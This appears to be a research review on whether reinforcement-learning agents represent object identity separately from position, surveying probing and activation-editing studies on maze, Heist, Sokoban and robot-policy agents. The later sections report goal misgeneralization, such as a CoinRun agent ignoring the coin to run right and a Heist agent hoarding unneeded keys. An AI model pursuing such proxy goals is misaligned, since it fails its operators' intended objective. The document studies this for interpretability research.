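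If the weights are a product, the unit combines the channels in the same way at every position and then weights the positions. When b(p) changes little across the patch of activity an object causes, the unit's input is roughly b(q) times the total activity in that patch, which is separable. If b(p) changes sharply within the patch, differences in the objects' widths matter again.

The index of the weights can be misleading when several objects are always present. Suppose one channel tracks cheese and another tracks the mouse, and each object is on the left or the right.

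| Dense unit | Cheese, left | Cheese, right | Mouse, left | Mouse, right | Index of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | –1 | –1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Both units receive the most input when the cheese is on the left and the mouse is on the right. The second unit's input is always half the first's plus 1, so the two carry the same information. Subtracting each channel's average weight before the decomposition removes the difference, provided a channel's total activity does not depend on where its object is.

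Duplicate channels also make the test unreliable. If two channels track cheese, a dense unit might use one for the left half of the image and the other for the right. Its weights would then be inseparable, even though it responded to cheese equally everywhere. The test result therefore needs to be checked against the unit's actual responses. The same applies to probes that read a whole set of maps.

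### Measurements in image classifiers

Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, came close to measuring separability throughout a network. They showed AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional and three dense layers, 362 white shapes on a black background. In each convolutional channel they tested only the central unit, because the other units are shifted copies of it.

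Pospisil and colleagues' score adds up the covariances between a unit's responses at every pair of positions, then divides by the largest total possible given how much the responses vary at each position. The score is 1 for a product with positive place preferences. It is also 1 for a sum, because adding a constant to a column does not change its covariance with other columns. The switching unit from earlier scores –0.5. They also tried the separability index but rejected it, because it gave higher scores to units that responded at few positions or to few shapes.

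One unit in the second convolutional layer behaved like the narrow-and-wide example. When the shapes moved 13 pixels from the centre of its receptive field, it still responded at 87 per cent of its maximum, but its preferences among the shapes barely correlated with those at the centre. Scores rose steadily in later layers, and from the fifth convolutional layer onwards the median was about as high as in neurons from monkeys' V4, or higher. In an untrained copy of the network, units in the dense layers rarely reached the trained units' median, so the high scores required training as well as convolution.

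The researchers excluded units with very sparse responses, so these results cover only units that responded to a reasonable number of shapes. The results are compatible with Ratan Murty and Arun's finding that sums describe a classifier's units better than products, because the score does not distinguish between sums and products.

Biscione and Bowers tested what networks learn about position by training them on objects in one place and testing them elsewhere. A VGG16 trained from scratch on handwritten letters at the left of the image identified about 5 per cent of letters correctly across the whole image, close to the 3.8 per cent expected from guessing. A copy first trained to classify photographs reached 84 per cent. In a similar test, a VGG16 with global average pooling got near-perfect results without pretraining, which suggests that the dense layers had caused most of the failure.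 But ResNet-50, which also has global average pooling, did poorly without pretraining. Its accuracy varied across the image in a checkerboard pattern, which researchers usually attribute to strides.

Training a network with some object at every location did not teach it to recognize every object everywhere. In one experiment, Biscione and Bowers divided the image into nine regions and trained VGG16 on two letters in each. The network then recognized letters only in the regions where they had appeared in training. In another, some letters appeared everywhere during training and others only in the top-right quarter, and the network did not fully learn to recognize the second group elsewhere. The maze agent's training was similar, since the mouse moved around the maze while the cheese stayed near the top-right corner. The agent's dense layer could therefore learn to respond differently to cheese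 elsewhere.

Networks trained to report position can also learn about identity. In *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) generated up to 100 million images, each with one object in a random position and pose. They trained copies of the same network to report the object's position, distance, rotation or category. The copies' activations were very similar until the last few layers, and in the early and middle layers, networks trained on different tasks often differed no more than networks trained on the same task from different random starting weights.

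The variety of the training images explained part of this similarity. Networks trained to report position encoded categories better in their middle layers if the images contained many categories rather than one. Networks trained to report categories encoded position better in their middle layers if position varied, although their last two layers became more invariant to it. An agent might therefore learn both "what" and "where" if both vary during training, even if its task mainly requires one. But Xie and colleagues measured whether a probe could decode each variable, which it can do whether or not the units are separable.

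Vision transformers, unlike convolutional networks, usually receive an explicit code for position. In two families of vision-language models, *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that probes could read each image patch's position from the early layers of the vision network but mostly not from the last ones. The trend is the opposite in VGG16, where the position signal has to spread from the borders. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) traced the signal in some transformers to a small set of features that are active at particular places. Interfering with these features made the networks less accurate at classifying photographs, so they used position even when the task was only to identify what a photograph showed.

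### Designs that impose a split

Some agent designers build the separation into the network. Robot policies often use a layer called spatial softmax, which converts each channel's map into positive weights that add up to 1, then outputs the weighted average horizontal and vertical coordinates. The channel indicates what the object is, and the coordinates indicate where it is. This would reduce the IMPALA network's 2,048 numbers to 64, but it discards how strongly each channel responded. It also fails when a channel responds to two objects. If there is a key at each side of the image, the average position is in the empty space between them.

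Alexander Mott and colleagues built an attention agent in 2019 that chooses which parts of the image to use. It sends out queries with a content part and a location part, and each place receives a score for how well it matches both. The agent adds the two scores and applies an exponential function, which turns the sum into a product:

attention weight ∝ exp(content score + location score) = exp(content score) × exp(location score)

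Before normalization, the weight from a single query is therefore a content preference times a location preference. But the agent uses several queries at once, and a sum of such products cannot always be written as one content preference times one location preference.

Pham and Cangelosi (2025), in *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, argue that this agent's attention maps are often displaced from the objects because its convolutional windows overlap. Their Interpretable Feature Extractor starts with windows that do not overlap, so each value in a map belongs to one patch of the image. It then multiplies all the channels at each location by a single attention weight and passes the result to ordinary convolutional layers. The weights show where the agent attends, but a person has to look at the image to see what is there.

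They tested the design on 57 Atari games, scoring human performance as 100 per cent. The table gives the median and mean scores. Their own table has the headings the other way round. This is probably a mistake, because a few very high scores usually pull the mean on Atari far above the median.

| Agent | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Standard convolutional agent | 140% | 922% |
| Overlapping windows with attention | 146% | 955% |
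| Non-overlapping windows with attention only | 134% | 896% |
| Full Interpretable Feature Extractor | 157% | 944% |

Non-overlapping windows alone slightly reduced performance, and the later convolutional layers made up for the loss. Pham and Cangelosi attribute the reduction to a loss of weight sharing, but non-overlapping windows still share their weights. A likelier cause is that the stride equals the width of the window, so convolution's guarantee holds only when an object moves by a whole number of windows. The full design outscored Mott and colleagues' agent on both measures in the six games compared. The evidence that its attention maps are clearer comes from looking at examples.

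In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) change the agent's input instead. A detector finds the objects in each frame, and a mask removes everything else. Object masks keep each object's appearance, binary masks replace all objects with identical white boxes, and class masks give each type of object its own shade. "Planes" separate object types most fully, by giving each type its own map. They also tested a list of object properties, including coordinates, with no image.

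The table shows scores in Ms. Pac-Man and in altered versions of two other games. In the altered Pong, the opponent stops moving while the ball travels towards the agent. Every agent scored a perfect 21 in the normal version.

| Input | Ms. Pac-Man | Altered Pong | Altered River Raid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pixels | 3,174 | –4.4 | 6,689 |
| Object masks | 5,880 | 20.0 | 2,904 |
| Binary masks | 4,833 | 11.3 | 2,705 |
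| Class masks | 4,549 | 8.3 | 2,833 |
| Planes | 7,188 | 12.4 | 2,932 |
| List of object properties | not given | –21.0 | not given |

Planes more than doubled the score in Ms. Pac-Man. In normal River Raid, the masked agents did about as well as the one that saw ordinary pixels, but in the altered version all the masks reduced the score by more than half, probably because they hide the river.

Agents trained on ordinary Pong often follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, which works until the opponent behaves differently. The masks reduced this problem, but not in proportion to how cleanly they separated "what" from "where". Object masks, which keep all the objects in one image, scored higher than planes, but the scores for planes were too uncertain to rank the two firmly. The list of properties separates identity from position most explicitly, but the agent that used it lost every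 point.

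## Agents that handle several objects

A response table needs rows for several objects, and an agent that pursues only a coin or a piece of cheese provides few. Heist, the Procgen maze with coloured keys and locks, provides four: a blue key, a green key, a red key and the gem that ends the level. A master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, supervised by Jonathan Shock, studied an agent trained on this game. The thesis comes closest to a direct test of separability because the researchers put different objects in the same place and compared the network's activity.

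The agent must collect the blue, green and red keys in that order to unlock the doors between it and the gem. Its network has five convolutional layers instead of IMPALA's 15, followed by dense layers. The researchers trained it with proximal policy optimization for about 800 million steps on an unlimited supply of random levels, and it learned to solve nearly all of them.

### Four objects in one place

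The researchers built a T-shaped maze with the agent at the base and one object at the end of an arm. They ran the agent through it once. At every step they gave the network four versions of the image, which differed only in the object at the target square. They averaged each channel's activation map to a single number and plotted it over the run, which gave four curves per channel.

In the maze agent, Mini and colleagues had found channels that track the cheese. In the thesis's agent, the same channels were active for all four objects, at a different level for each, rather than separate channels for each key. The correlation between the four objects' curves averaged 0.956 in a late convolutional layer called conv3a and 0.931 in the next one, conv4a. The thesis concludes that the agent encodes which object is the target by how strongly a shared channel is active, rather than by which channel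 is active.

These correlations cannot show whether the channels multiply or add, because correlation is unaffected by both scaling and shifting. The table gives the average activity of three invented channels at three steps of a run.

| Channel | Blue key at the target | Gem at the target | Gap between the curves | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds an object signal | 2, 4, 3 | 5, 7, 6 | 3, 3, 3 | 1 |
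| Multiplies by an object signal | 2, 4, 3 | 4, 8, 6 | 2, 4, 3 | 1 |
| Ignores the object | 2, 4, 3 | 2, 4, 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 |

The thesis describes the real curves as parallel and vertically separated, which suggests a sum, but this set-up would produce an additive pattern in almost any convolutional network. Because the object stands still, the patch of activity it causes adds the same amount to the map's average at every step, as long as the agent is too far away to affect the same units. The walls and the agent's path are also identical in all four versions, which raises the correlations even for channels that barely respond to the target.

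A more basic problem is that the columns of this table are steps in a run, not places. The target square never changed, so the experiment shows that a channel can respond to the four objects with four different strengths at one place. The channel's units are separable only if those strengths keep the same ratios at other places. Even if the target had moved, averaging over the map would have hidden most failures of this kind. For example, the filter described earlier, whose units switch between a narrow and a wide object, has the same map total for both. To test separability, an experimenter would have to move each object through many squares and record single units.

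### Redirecting the agent

The researchers also tested whether activation levels affect the agent's choices. They placed the four objects in the arms of a cross-shaped maze without locks, so the agent could go straight to any of them. By default, it went to the blue key first in 93 per cent of runs. When they added 4.8 to every activation in conv4a, it went to the green key in 94 per cent. Subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key in 52 per cent. The agent could still find its way through the maze.

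Adding the same number at every position gives the network no information about where the green key is. If the agent still finds the key, the rest of the network's activity must supply the location, while the added number changes only which object the agent goes for. This would be good evidence that the network can change "what" without disturbing "where", but only if the objects switch arms between trials. Otherwise, the added number might make the agent favour one direction of travel. The researchers varied where each object lay within its arm, which does not rule out that possibility.

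The researchers suggest that activation levels track progress through the game. In one channel of conv4a, the average activity rose from –12.6 at the start of an episode to –0.8 at the end, jumping whenever the agent collected something. Raising all the activations would therefore imitate a later stage, when the blue key is gone and the green one is next. The researchers acknowledge that this does not explain why lowering them favours the red key. It also fits poorly with the result from an earlier layer, conv2a, where raising the activations by 0.3 sent the agent to the red key in 75 per cent of runs. Because the keys always come in the same order, the agent never has to distinguish a key's colour from the stage of the game. A signal for "the blue key is next" and a signal for "no key collected yet" would look the same in every training level that has keys.

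In another experiment, the researchers set the activations in chosen regions of the map to zero. In the cross maze, the agent always went to the one arm they had left alone. When they shuffled the objects among the arms, the agent still avoided the zeroed regions, whatever they contained. Changing only 13 of the 32 channels produced this effect every time.

Zeroing a whole region erases any sign that an object is there, so the agent should avoid it under almost any encoding, whether or not that encoding separates identity from location. The result with 13 channels is more informative because the other 19 still carried whatever they normally carry about the object, yet the agent was not attracted to it. The 13 channels therefore seem to signal that a place is worth visiting, in a form that works for all four objects.

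The thesis attributes this signal to negative activations, which mark the areas the agent still has to visit and fade as it collects objects. This explanation requires the later layers to receive the negative values. If the next step rectifies the activations, it sets those values to zero, and zeroing a region can then affect the later layers only by removing positive values.

### What the probes and autoencoders found

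Linear probes on each layer predicted which object the agent should collect next and which direction it should move in. The table lists the percentage of correct predictions, with the dense layers labelled fc.

| Fact to read | conv1a | conv2a | conv3a | conv4a | fc1 | fc2 | fc3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next object | 20.0 | 96.6 | 99.3 | 97.6 | 87.5 | 76.8 | 20.4 |
| Direction to move | 25.1 | 42.7 | 63.6 | 51.7 | 62.9 | 67.3 | 21.1 |

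The thesis interprets this as two stages, in which the convolutional layers identify the goal and the dense layers compute how to reach it. The evidence for the first stage is stronger than for the second. Accuracy for the next object clearly falls in the dense layers, but accuracy for direction is only 3.7 percentage points higher in fc2 than in conv3a. The direction to move also differs from the object's location, because the route to a key on the right may start by going left.

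The results at both ends of the network are odd. In conv1a, five single channels could each detect the blue key with more than 90 per cent accuracy, five the red key and three the gem. A probe that receives all the channels should do at least as well as the best one, unless it was trained to predict something different or failed to train. An agent that reliably moves the right way needs information about direction close to its output, so the chance accuracy in fc3 may be due to a failure of the probe.

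The researchers also trained sparse autoencoders on conv3a and conv4a, with four latents for every channel. The latents behaved like the channels. When the researchers set a single latent to high values at one place, it could draw the agent away from several different objects, depending on the value. If each channel mixed several object-specific features, the autoencoders might have separated them into a blue-key latent, a gem latent and so on. The researchers therefore take the result as evidence that objects really do share channels.

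That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the autoencoders reproduced nearly all the variance in the activations. With four latents per channel, an autoencoder can do this by copying each channel, using one latent for its positive values and another for its negative ones. Latents that copy the channels would show the same pattern as the channels. A stronger penalty on activity would discourage copying.

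The researchers also note that they studied only one game and one small network, and that most of the results come from a single checkpoint, a copy of the network saved during training. The general pattern persisted at other checkpoints, but the roles of particular channels changed. Most of the successful changes to single channels required values above the 99.9th percentile of normal activity. Setting regions to zero keeps activity within the normal range, so the researchers trust that experiment most.

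### Path channels in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a puzzle game on a grid, the agent pushes boxes onto target squares. It cannot pull them, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examines a network trained on this game by reinforcement learning. The network is recurrent, meaning it carries activations from one step to the next. It has three convolutional layers of 32 channels each and runs through them three times before every move. Each channel is a map the same size as the board, with one unit for each square.

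Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels by hand and sorted them by what a high value at a square indicates.

| Group | Meaning of a high value at a square | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | A box will leave this square in the channel's direction | 20 |
| Agent movement | The agent will leave this square in the channel's direction | 10 |
| Combined paths | Two or more of these directions at once | 29 |
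| Next action, local | The agent is here and will move in this direction next | 4 |
| Next action, everywhere | The agent will move in this direction next, wherever it is | 4 |
| Objects | A target, a box or the agent is here | 8 |
| Unlabelled | No clear pattern | 21 |

They call the first three groups path channels. Each box-movement channel represents one push direction, and the position of the activity in it gives the square where the push starts. A plan to push a box down twice and then right twice appears as two active squares in a "down" channel and two in a "right" channel.

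The weights between these channels build the plan. If a box is on the second square of a row and a target is on the fifth, the first layers activate the "right" channel at the second square and at the fourth, from which a push to the right would reach the target. One set of weights then copies activity one square further along in the channel's direction, and another copies it one square back. Both reach the third square, which completes the path. Weaker weights pass activity between the channels for different directions, so paths can turn corners. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which the same weights spread back along the path until the plan disappears and an alternative replaces it.

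Several boxes create a binding problem, because two of them may have to cross the same square in different directions. The network handles this partly by using separate channels for the near and distant future. Before the first box crosses, its move is active in a short-term channel and the second box's move is active in a long-term one. After the first box crosses, the second box's move shifts to the short-term channel.

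To check their labels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the channels had stored from the previous step, so that the network had to recompute their values from the current image. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced it by 41.3 per cent, so the difference is not due to the number of channels. They also edited the channels to make the agent take a different action, which worked in 86.3 per cent of cases for the box-movement channels and 53.2 per cent for the agent-movement channels. The second figure is lower partly because the agent-movement channels have no effect when the agent is pushing a box.

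The weights do not seem to depend on particular squares. The agent had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 level when the researchers multiplied the plan-building weights by 1.4. They found the same kinds of weights in four other networks trained from different random starts.

### Reading the plan square by square

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, had already found such plans with probes in a similar network. For every square of an 8-by-8 board, they probed for the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each has five possible values, the four directions and "never".

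Their smallest probe receives only the 32 activations at the square it makes a prediction about. It has 160 weights, 32 for each answer, and uses the same weights for all 64 squares. Adding the activations at the eight neighbouring squares hardly improved the predictions, although adding the neighbours helped a great deal when the probes received the raw board instead. The network therefore stores the plan for a square at that square, in a format that varies little across the board.

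Interventions supported this. A probe had learned a list of 32 numbers for each answer, and Bush and colleagues added these lists to the activations at chosen squares. In levels designed with a short and a long route, they added the list for "never" on the short route and the list for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They made 25 designs for each type of level and used eight rotated or mirrored versions of each design, so the same lists had to work in different parts of the board.

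| Intervention | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the long route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Same, with random lists | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Agent pushes the box along the long route | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Same, with random lists | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Reading and editing the channels directly can work better than using probes. In Taufeeque and colleagues' tests, using probes changed the action in 82.5 per cent of cases for box movements and 20.7 per cent for agent movements, both lower than the rates for editing the channels directly. The researchers suggest that the probes also put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan.

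### Is a planned move a "what"?

The Sokoban network clearly represents some information separately from place, but that information is mostly about moves rather than objects. A box on a given square activates the "right" channel in one level and the "down" channel in another, depending on where the walls and targets are. If an experimenter built a response table with objects as rows and filled each cell from a different level, the entries would vary for reasons unrelated to the object or the square. The index could then be low even though the channel represents the same move on every square.

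The table would look very different if its rows were planned directions. An ideal "right" channel responds to one direction at every square, which makes it separable. The channels that spread the next action over the whole board are also invariant to place. Taufeeque and colleagues did not calculate a separability index, but the success of a single probe for all squares suggests that it would be high for many of the path channels. Convolution partly explains this, but training also had to make each channel represent one direction, and the 29 combined channels show that it only partly did so.

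Sokoban also gives an agent little reason to learn about identity, because all the boxes are alike and any box can go on any target. Only eight of the 96 channels mainly mark objects, and most of those mark targets. Identity matters more in Heist, where the agent has to know which key comes next, but single channels seem to respond to several objects. Neither network has the set of one-object detectors that the cheese channels might suggest, and neither study shows that identity and place combine multiplicatively.

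### Other game agents

The blog post *Searching for Goals* describes an attempt to find goals in an agent that plays Craftax, a Minecraft-inspired game about gathering resources, making tools and fighting monsters. The agent is a transformer with about five million weights and receives a symbolic description of the scene instead of an image. Probes on the agent's activations accurately predicted which of several goals it would pursue, but probes on the raw observation did equally well, because the agent's surroundings and inventory usually make the next step obvious. Adding the activation probes' directions to the activations did not change what the agent pursued.

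The same concern applies to Heist. If the blue key is still in the maze, it is the next target, so a probe can reach 99.3 per cent by detecting which keys are left. The offset and zeroing experiments show that the agent's activity affects its choices, but not that the agent uses the signal the probe reads.

In Craftax, changing weights worked better than changing activations. The researchers trained copies of the agent to pursue a single goal, such as killing cows, then transferred the weights that had changed most to the original agent. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough to make the original do as well as the copy. The goal an agent pursues may therefore depend on how its weights respond to objects, even when it has no separate signal for its current goal.

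Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf (2024), in *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics*, trained agents on versions of Pong with one or two balls. They traced which objects in the image contributed to the activity of units in the last layer before the output. Many units depended on a ball together with one of the paddles. A table of responses to one object at a time would misdescribe such units, because they may respond to the ball's position relative to the paddle. When the agents could reach only one ball, their attention to each ball matched which one they chose to hit. The method measures how much each object contributes to a unit's activity, but it does not separate the object's identity from its position.

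### Robot policies

Recent robot policies operate in scenes with many objects. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as which object to pick up, and outputs the robot's movements. These models usually learn from recorded demonstrations rather than rewards, so they provide only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning.

In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025), probes on one such model, OpenVLA, identified relations between objects with more than 90 per cent accuracy in most of its 33 layers. But the objects were in the same places in all ten tasks, except for two black bowls. The researchers point out that a probe could therefore give the right answer for most relations without using any information about the scene.

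*ProbeAct* (2026) measured position more directly, by training probes to predict objects' three-dimensional coordinates from a policy's activations. Probes given a 4-by-4 grid of image activations did better at every layer than probes given the grid's average, so much of the information about an object's position lies in which part of the grid is active, as in a convolutional map. Predictions were best in the early to middle layers and got worse in deeper ones. The researchers scored the predictions by matching them to the real positions with an algorithm that finds the best overall pairing. A probe could therefore score well by locating all the occupied places without identifying which object was in each, so the test does not cover binding.

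Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of identity in *Encoded but Not in Control*. They kept each scene fixed but changed the instruction to name a different object that was visible and within reach. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the robot went for each object.

| Policy | Setting | Object now named | Object originally named |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Simulation | 13.0 | 86.5 |
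| GR00T N1.7 | Simulation | 1.3 | 96.5 |
| FastWAM | Simulation | 0.5 | 98.3 |
| LingBot-VA | Simulation | 1.8 | 96.3 |
| π0.5 | Real robot | 10.8 | 80.8 |
| GR00T N1.7 | Real robot | 4.2 | 94.2 |

Linear probes could still recover the newly named object from the activations with high accuracy, so the policies encoded the instruction but mostly did not act on it. In the simulated scenes, FastWAM completed the original task in 87 per cent of trials when the instruction was an unrelated sentence. Training on these tasks also shifted the activations of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 from grouping mainly by object to grouping mainly by scene.

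The probes recovered an object named in words, which is different from recognizing that object in the image. The experiment also can't show whether the robots had learned to pick up a particular carton or to reach for a particular spot in that scene, because the original object always stayed in its original place. Both would produce the same results. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to swap the positions of two objects and leave everything else unchanged.

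## Does separability let us read off what an agent is after?

Suppose an agent's visual features did turn out to be separable. A researcher would still have to get from the features to the goal. The argument that separability helps runs as follows:

1. Many goals concern a kind of object, wherever it happens to be.
2. If a network represents what an object is in the same way at every place, one probe can find that kind of object everywhere.
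3. A researcher can then change the represented object while keeping its place, or change the place while keeping the object, and see which change alters the agent's behaviour.
4. Separability therefore makes it easier to find out what the agent is pursuing.

### Goals that are not objects

An agent that wants cheese fits the first premise, but the best-known experiments on goal misgeneralization found agents that do not. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested it with the coin in random places it could reach. The agent dodged enemies and obstacles as well as before, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

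An agent like this still picks up many coins by running into them. In the paper *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained the same way collected the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, and a baseline agent did so in 55.50 per cent. Better avoidance of monsters and lava could explain the whole difference. In one level, the agent kept jumping up and down at the far end while the coin lay to its left.

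"The end of the level" might mean a place, a wall or a direction. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. But the value function, computed from the same convolutional layers, gave its highest estimate just before the agent passed the wall. In 950 images from different stages of levels, a visible coin made no discernible difference to that estimate. So two outputs of the same network favoured different things, one moving right and the other being at the wall. Moving right is neither an object nor a place, so a response table has no entry for it.

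Goals that do concern objects can be ambiguous too. In another experiment, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze. The researchers then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. Excluding trials where the red line blocked the way to the gem, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time in 102 trials. We could not have predicted this by separating identity from place, because colour and shape are both part of an object's identity.

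The agent may also pursue an object that was only a means to the reward. Langosco and colleagues adapted Heist so that the agent earned points for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory display at the top right. A feature that responds to keys the same way wherever they appear could produce this mistake.

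A defender can reply that the argument does not require every goal to be an object. If a network represents an object's identity separately from its place, a goal that is a place should also be easy to recognize, because replacing the object there would not change the agent's behaviour. This reply works when the goal is to reach the corner of the maze, but not when it is to move right, which is a direction rather than a place.

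An agent may also have mixed goals. Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the maze agent had to choose at a junction between the cheese and the top-right corner. A simple statistical model predicted the choice correctly 82.4 per cent of the time from three distances: from the cheese to the corner, from the junction to the cheese in a straight line, and from the junction to the cheese along the path. Always predicting "cheese" would have been right 71.4 per cent of the time. The agent seems to pursue both the object and the place, so a list of its visual features could reveal both goals without showing which one it would favour in a given maze.

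### When 68 numbers can replace 256

Heist has four objects, and the last convolutional block of the basic IMPALA network has 64 positions, so a full response table for one unit has 4 × 64 = 256 entries. If the unit is separable, 4 + 64 = 68 numbers are enough, one for each object and one for each position.

Separability shortens the experiment as well as the description. A researcher could test one object at all 64 places and the other three at just one of those places. These 67 measurements determine the remaining 189 entries, provided the unit responds to the first object at the shared place.

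But this only works if the unit is separable, and the 67 measurements cannot show that it is, so the researcher also has to test some of the predicted entries. If at least a tenth of them are wrong, testing 29 at random gives a better than 95 per cent chance of finding an error. That brings the total to 96 measurements, still far fewer than 256. But if the predictions for the other three objects fail at just one place, the same 29 tests have only about a 40 per cent chance of revealing it.

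The second premise also requires more than separable units. Units that each respond to one object at one place are all separable, but a probe trained to tell two objects apart on the left would rely on units that don't respond when the objects are on the right. For one probe to work everywhere, the same units have to respond in many places, and respond more strongly to the same objects in each place.

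In a convolutional layer, a researcher can get this more directly by applying one list of channel weights at every position, as Bush and colleagues did in Sokoban. A probe can also have a separate weight for each channel at each position. In *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024) propose using singular value decomposition to split such a probe into channel lists and position lists, and apply this to a probe for cheese. In a layer the size of the one Mini and colleagues studied, the full probe would have 32,768 weights, while a single pair of lists would have 128 + 256 = 384. If a single pair closely matched the full probe, though, that would partly be due to what the probe was trained to detect, since a probe for "cheese anywhere" is separable almost by design.

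A researcher can still read an inseparable code by training a different probe for each place, which worked well for the squares of the board in OthelloGPT. Separability reduces the number of examples needed, since each of these probes needs its own. This matters little in a game where a program can put cheese on any square, but it matters more for a robot, or wherever the researcher has few examples of an object outside its usual place.

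### Having information and using it

The agent may ignore what a probe finds, just as the robot policies that Jiang and colleagues tested mostly ignored the newly named object. The third premise therefore requires an intervention. The table shows what the two changes should do if the agent has been going to cheese in the top-right corner.

| What the agent pursues | Replace the cheese, keep the place | Move the cheese |
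|---|---|---|
| Cheese anywhere | Stops going to the corner | Follows the cheese |
| The corner | Still goes to the corner | Still goes to the corner |
| Cheese, but only in the corner | Stops going to the corner | Stops going to the corner and does not follow the cheese |

If the outcome of a move is unclear, for example because the agent wanders, a researcher needs both changes to tell the three goals apart by elimination. The researcher can make either change in the level itself, without knowing anything about the network, as Langosco and colleagues did when they moved the coin. Changing the activations instead is useful when the researcher cannot rearrange the scene, but it requires a way to alter one variable without altering the other.

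In 200 mazes, Mini and colleagues replaced the values of the 11 channels that track the cheese with values from other mazes. The agent's most likely move at the junction changed in 40 per cent of cases when the new values came from a maze with the cheese elsewhere, and in 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, but not only, through the cheese's position.

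Oozeer and colleagues redesign the network to make the link from probe to behaviour easier to trace. They replace rectification with the product of two convolutions, so researchers can work out from the weights exactly which patterns in a layer's input drive a given probe. The modified network learned about as well as a simplified IMPALA network on Maze, Heist and two other Procgen games. Their preliminary results in the maze suggest the agent uses what the probes detect.

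In small worlds, we can infer an agent's goal from its path without looking inside the network. On a grid of 20 by 20 squares, Langosco and colleagues compared how well two kinds of model explain a path. One kind heads for a particular square, and the other reacts only to what is directly in front of it. A path to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of coming from a goal-directed agent, compared with 0.0674 for a path that wandered at random until it met a remembered route. But the method needs a list of possible goals, and they note that the calculation soon becomes infeasible in larger environments.

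### Does channel 55 represent a belief or a motive?

An intervention can change where an agent goes without showing whether the researcher has found a goal. In the maze agent, a high value in one part of channel 55 can draw the mouse to the matching part of the maze. When Mini and colleagues' work first appeared online, a reader asked why they described this channel as part of the agent's "cheese-seeking motivation". It could simply encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is, which we would expect to change when the cheese moves.

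One of the researchers' two answers was that several channels encode the cheese's location but seem to make the agent more likely to pursue it under slightly different conditions. For instance, editing channel 42 had a more local effect than editing channel 55. The channels would not need to differ in this way if they only recorded the cheese's position.

The other answer was that any motivation in a network must ultimately consist of operations that are not themselves motivations. On this view, "motivation" is shorthand for whatever part of the computation draws the agent to a target that moves with the cheese, so changing the agent's representation of the cheese's location counts as changing part of the motivation.

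The reader accepted that motives must reduce to simple operations and that editing a belief can redirect the mouse, but objected that such edits would not reliably control a more capable agent. If an agent makes complicated plans, no simple edit to its beliefs will reliably produce a whole class of behaviour, such as petting every cat in the environment. Other parts of the agent may allow such control, and the reader would reserve the word "values" for those. The researcher agreed about the limits of editing beliefs, but was more interested in how training builds motives than in controlling agents this way.

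The interventions fit the reader's interpretation of channel 55 well. The researchers subtracted the effect of the cheese in one maze from the activations in another. The agent then ignored the cheese in the second maze if it was within about two squares of where the cheese had been in the first, and often behaved as if there were no cheese. The edit seems to hide cheese at one location, and the attraction to cheese could lie entirely in the later layers.

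The argument about separability has a serious gap, because an agent can have separable units for objects it avoids as well as objects it seeks. A CoinRun agent, for example, has good reason to detect monsters wherever they are, since it has to avoid them. The response tables for a separable monster unit and a separable coin unit would be equally tidy. They would show which object each unit prefers, but not which object the agent approaches. To find the agent's preferences, a researcher has to trace how the unit's signal affects the agent's actions, ideally when the desired object changes but the layout doesn't. This is possible in Heist, where the next target changes as the agent collects keys, and adding a constant to one layer can redirect the agent to a different key.

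### When the reward never moves

Goal misgeneralization is most likely when the rewarded object is always in the same place, which is also when training does the least to make a network separate the object from its place. Reward depends only on how the network acts in the training levels. If the cheese is always in the corner in those levels, two networks that act identically in them earn the same reward, even if they would respond differently to cheese elsewhere.

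This could happen in the dense layer of an IMPALA-style network. The layer has separate weights for each position, and training changes each weight in proportion to the activation it multiplies. Suppose a channel is active only where there is cheese. If the cheese is always at the top right during training, the channel is always inactive at the bottom left, so its weights there keep their random starting values. When cheese later appears at the bottom left, those random weights determine the dense layer's response. Convolutional filters don't have this problem because they use the same weights at every position.

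Separability therefore seems likely to be missing where a researcher would most want it, at least in the later layers. This is an inference from how training works, and no one has measured it.

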